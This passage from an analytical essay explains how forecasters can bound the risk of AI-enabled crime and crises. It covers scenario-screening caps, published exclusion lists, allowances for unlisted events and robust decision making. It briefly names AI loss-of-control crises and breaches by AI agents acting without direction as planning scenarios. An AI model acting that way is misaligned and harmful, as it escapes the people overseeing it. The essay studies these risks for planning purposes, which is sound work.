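| Hijacked delivery drones | No | 1% | $40 million | $0.4 million |
| Forged satellite images disrupt trading | No | 0.4% | $100 million | $0.4 million |
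| Hijacked self-driving taxis | No | 0.1% | $300 million | $0.3 million |

An analyst who counts only crimes that have already happened keeps the top three rows, which total $330 million a year.

Now suppose the analyst may drop scenarios only under these conditions:

- Each dropped scenario has an expected loss below $5 million a year, even if its true probability is ten times the estimate.
- The probabilities of all the dropped scenarios add up to no more than 1% a year.
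- Their expected losses add up to no more than $10 million a year.

The blackout, the corrupted payment records and the epidemic go back into the range immediately. Each of the last three scenarios has a low enough probability to drop on its own, but together their probabilities add up to 1.5%, so one has to stay. If the analyst keeps the drones, the other two add up to 0.5%. The total rises to about $1.03 billion, more than three times the first figure, and the dropped scenarios account for only $0.7 million.

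The cap on combined probability protects against mistakes about consequences. If the analyst has badly underestimated what forged satellite images could do, the chance that at least one dropped scenario happens in a given year is still no more than 0.5%. This holds even if the scenarios are linked, because the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

That cap isn't enough by itself. An analyst could split the epidemic into 2,000 versions, each with a different pathogen or city and an expected loss of $250,000. Every version would be small enough to drop, and together they would have only a 0.05% probability. The cap on combined expected loss prevents the analyst from dropping them all, because their expected losses still add up to $500 million.

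Nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented epidemic. The tenfold allowance partly addresses this by making analysts less likely to drop a scenario because of a bad guess. But it also keeps more scenarios on the list, and someone could always invent a harm large enough to outweigh any tiny probability. Analysts should therefore also require that someone can describe how a scenario would lead to the harm.

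### Publishing what was left out

Analysts should also publish what they dropped and why. Bank supervisors already expect something similar. Under the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a bank that excludes an important risk from its scenarios should explain and document the decision. For the invented crimes, a list could look like this:

| Left out | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
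| Forged satellite images disrupt trading | Too small, at $0.4 million a year | A forgery halts a major exchange for an hour |
| Hijacked self-driving taxis | Too small, at $0.3 million a year | Fleets grow tenfold, or one person takes over several cars at once |
| Breaches by AI agents that nobody directed | Outside the scope, because this is not misuse | The separate forecast that covers them ends |
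| AI-written rumours start a bank run | No basis for an estimate | Investigators trace a bank run to such rumours |

The last row has no numbers, so it can't count towards either cap. The analyst therefore has to label the total as incomplete, as climate scientists did with rapid ice loss, but preferably with the label next to the total.

The column on reopening matters because the reasons for a range can go out of date. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tracking every assumption in a risk model, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. They generally agreed that new evidence, not just a fixed schedule, should prompt updates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result could justify reopening the range.

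A public list of exclusions might show attackers where defenders aren't looking. Jackson and colleagues report support for sharing general findings widely while giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies. People who want an exclusion may also write a convincing reason for it, as Japan's nuclear operators did for excluding the loss of all power. Someone independent should therefore review the reasons, and the list makes that possible.

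### Room for what nobody listed

Even a careful list of scenarios will miss some. *Dark Speculation* leaves unimagined events out of its estimate and warns that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. A forecaster can instead reserve a share of the total for events not on the list.

That share can be estimated from past incidents. If 3 of the 20 serious incidents in a year fit nothing on the list written the year before, it would make sense to reserve about 15%. Assuming unlisted crimes cost as much on average as listed ones, this raises the $1.03 billion to about $1.21 billion. With only 20 incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but it can't be 0% because some incidents were unlisted.

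Forecasters can correct their intervals similarly. Suppose someone's 90% intervals have contained the truth only 60% of the time. If their errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, their intervals need to be about twice as wide on that scale. A forecast of 10 to 100 hours for an AI agent's time horizon would become roughly 3 to 300 hours.

Widening a range equally on both sides assumes that the forecaster errs equally in both directions. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. The actual results fell in "the far right tail" of their forecast distributions. Forecasters with that record should move their forecasts up as well as widen them, but a correction based on benchmark scores may not suit a forecast of terrorism.

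The range also has to allow for errors in the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging the results. In weather forecasting, weighting models by their past accuracy has produced well-calibrated probabilities. AI risk models don't yet have enough of a track record to be weighted this way, but disagreement between them would still show which assumptions matter most.

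### Plans that work in many futures

In robust decision making, analysts focus on comparing plans rather than predicting the future. They test each plan against many futures and look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them, even if it isn't the best in any.

Suppose one plan saves £900 million if AI progress accelerates and loses £200 million otherwise, while another saves £100 million either way. On average, the first plan saves £240 million if the chance of acceleration is 40%, but loses £145 million if the chance is 5%. An official who can only say that the chance is between 5% and 40% has a good reason to choose the second plan.

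Defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used this approach for years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from August 2026, applies it to what governments would need to do in an AI crisis. The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered the different combinations. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

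They then rated government capabilities against each scenario, asking whether the government could use each one in time without special preparation, whether it had a substitute, how much it would help, and what damage it might do. Finally, they ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, such as "helps without backfiring" and "has no substitute".

The capabilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing on how likely each crisis is. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis from unfolding. Mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

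The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each. The mix of scenarios also weights the results implicitly. If half of the scenarios involve fast AI progress, a plan suited to fast progress will score well, as if the researchers had given that future a 50% chance. They chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted a combination, and most of their scenarios resemble the British government's "Take-Off" more than its "Slow Burn", a problem they acknowledge. A simple check would be to double the weight of each group of scenarios in turn and see whether the ranking changes.

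### When should planners look again?

The study does not specify when a government should act on its plans. Sarma and colleagues, who want planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, suggest concrete triggers for reassessment, including AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for a review of any plan that assumes slow progress.

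They also vary the timing of the response by subject. Security measures should follow as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if no product has it yet. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, but governments have to build the means to deliver it beforehand.

Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. They think the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

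That is reasonable, but a trigger without consequences is easy to ignore. Planners could set a review date and name the person responsible, but leave the outcome open. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models works roughly like this.

### Can a range that covers everything guide anyone?

One objection to widening the range is that a forecast compatible with every future is useless. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry, that catastrophic tail risks can justify almost any level of spending. Excessive precaution also does harm, for example through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In response, Sarma and colleagues favour actions that are useful in many scenarios, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.

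A wide range can still support a decision, as the invented crimes show. If the chance of an epidemic could be ten times lower or higher than the estimate, the total runs from about $580 million to $5.5 billion a year. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved every loss would be worth buying anywhere in that range, since it would save at least $290 million. Under the narrower forecast of $330 million, it would save only $165 million and look like a waste of money. If the safeguard cost $400 million, the choice would depend on the chance of an epidemic, so that estimate would be the most worth improving.

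Robust decision making answers the objection most directly because it ranks actions. Matching the bound to the purpose also helps, as does using a reverse test to find a step common to many attacks. Dark speculation, exclusion lists and a share for "none of the above" make a range more complete or make its limits clearer, but they don't help anyone decide what to do with it.

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from other fields. Banks have used reverse stress tests, insurers have priced imagined attacks, and weather forecasters have averaged models. Robust decision making has been tried on AI crises in one small pilot. The screening rule with its two caps is supported only by arithmetic, and nobody has shown that it would improve a real AI forecast.
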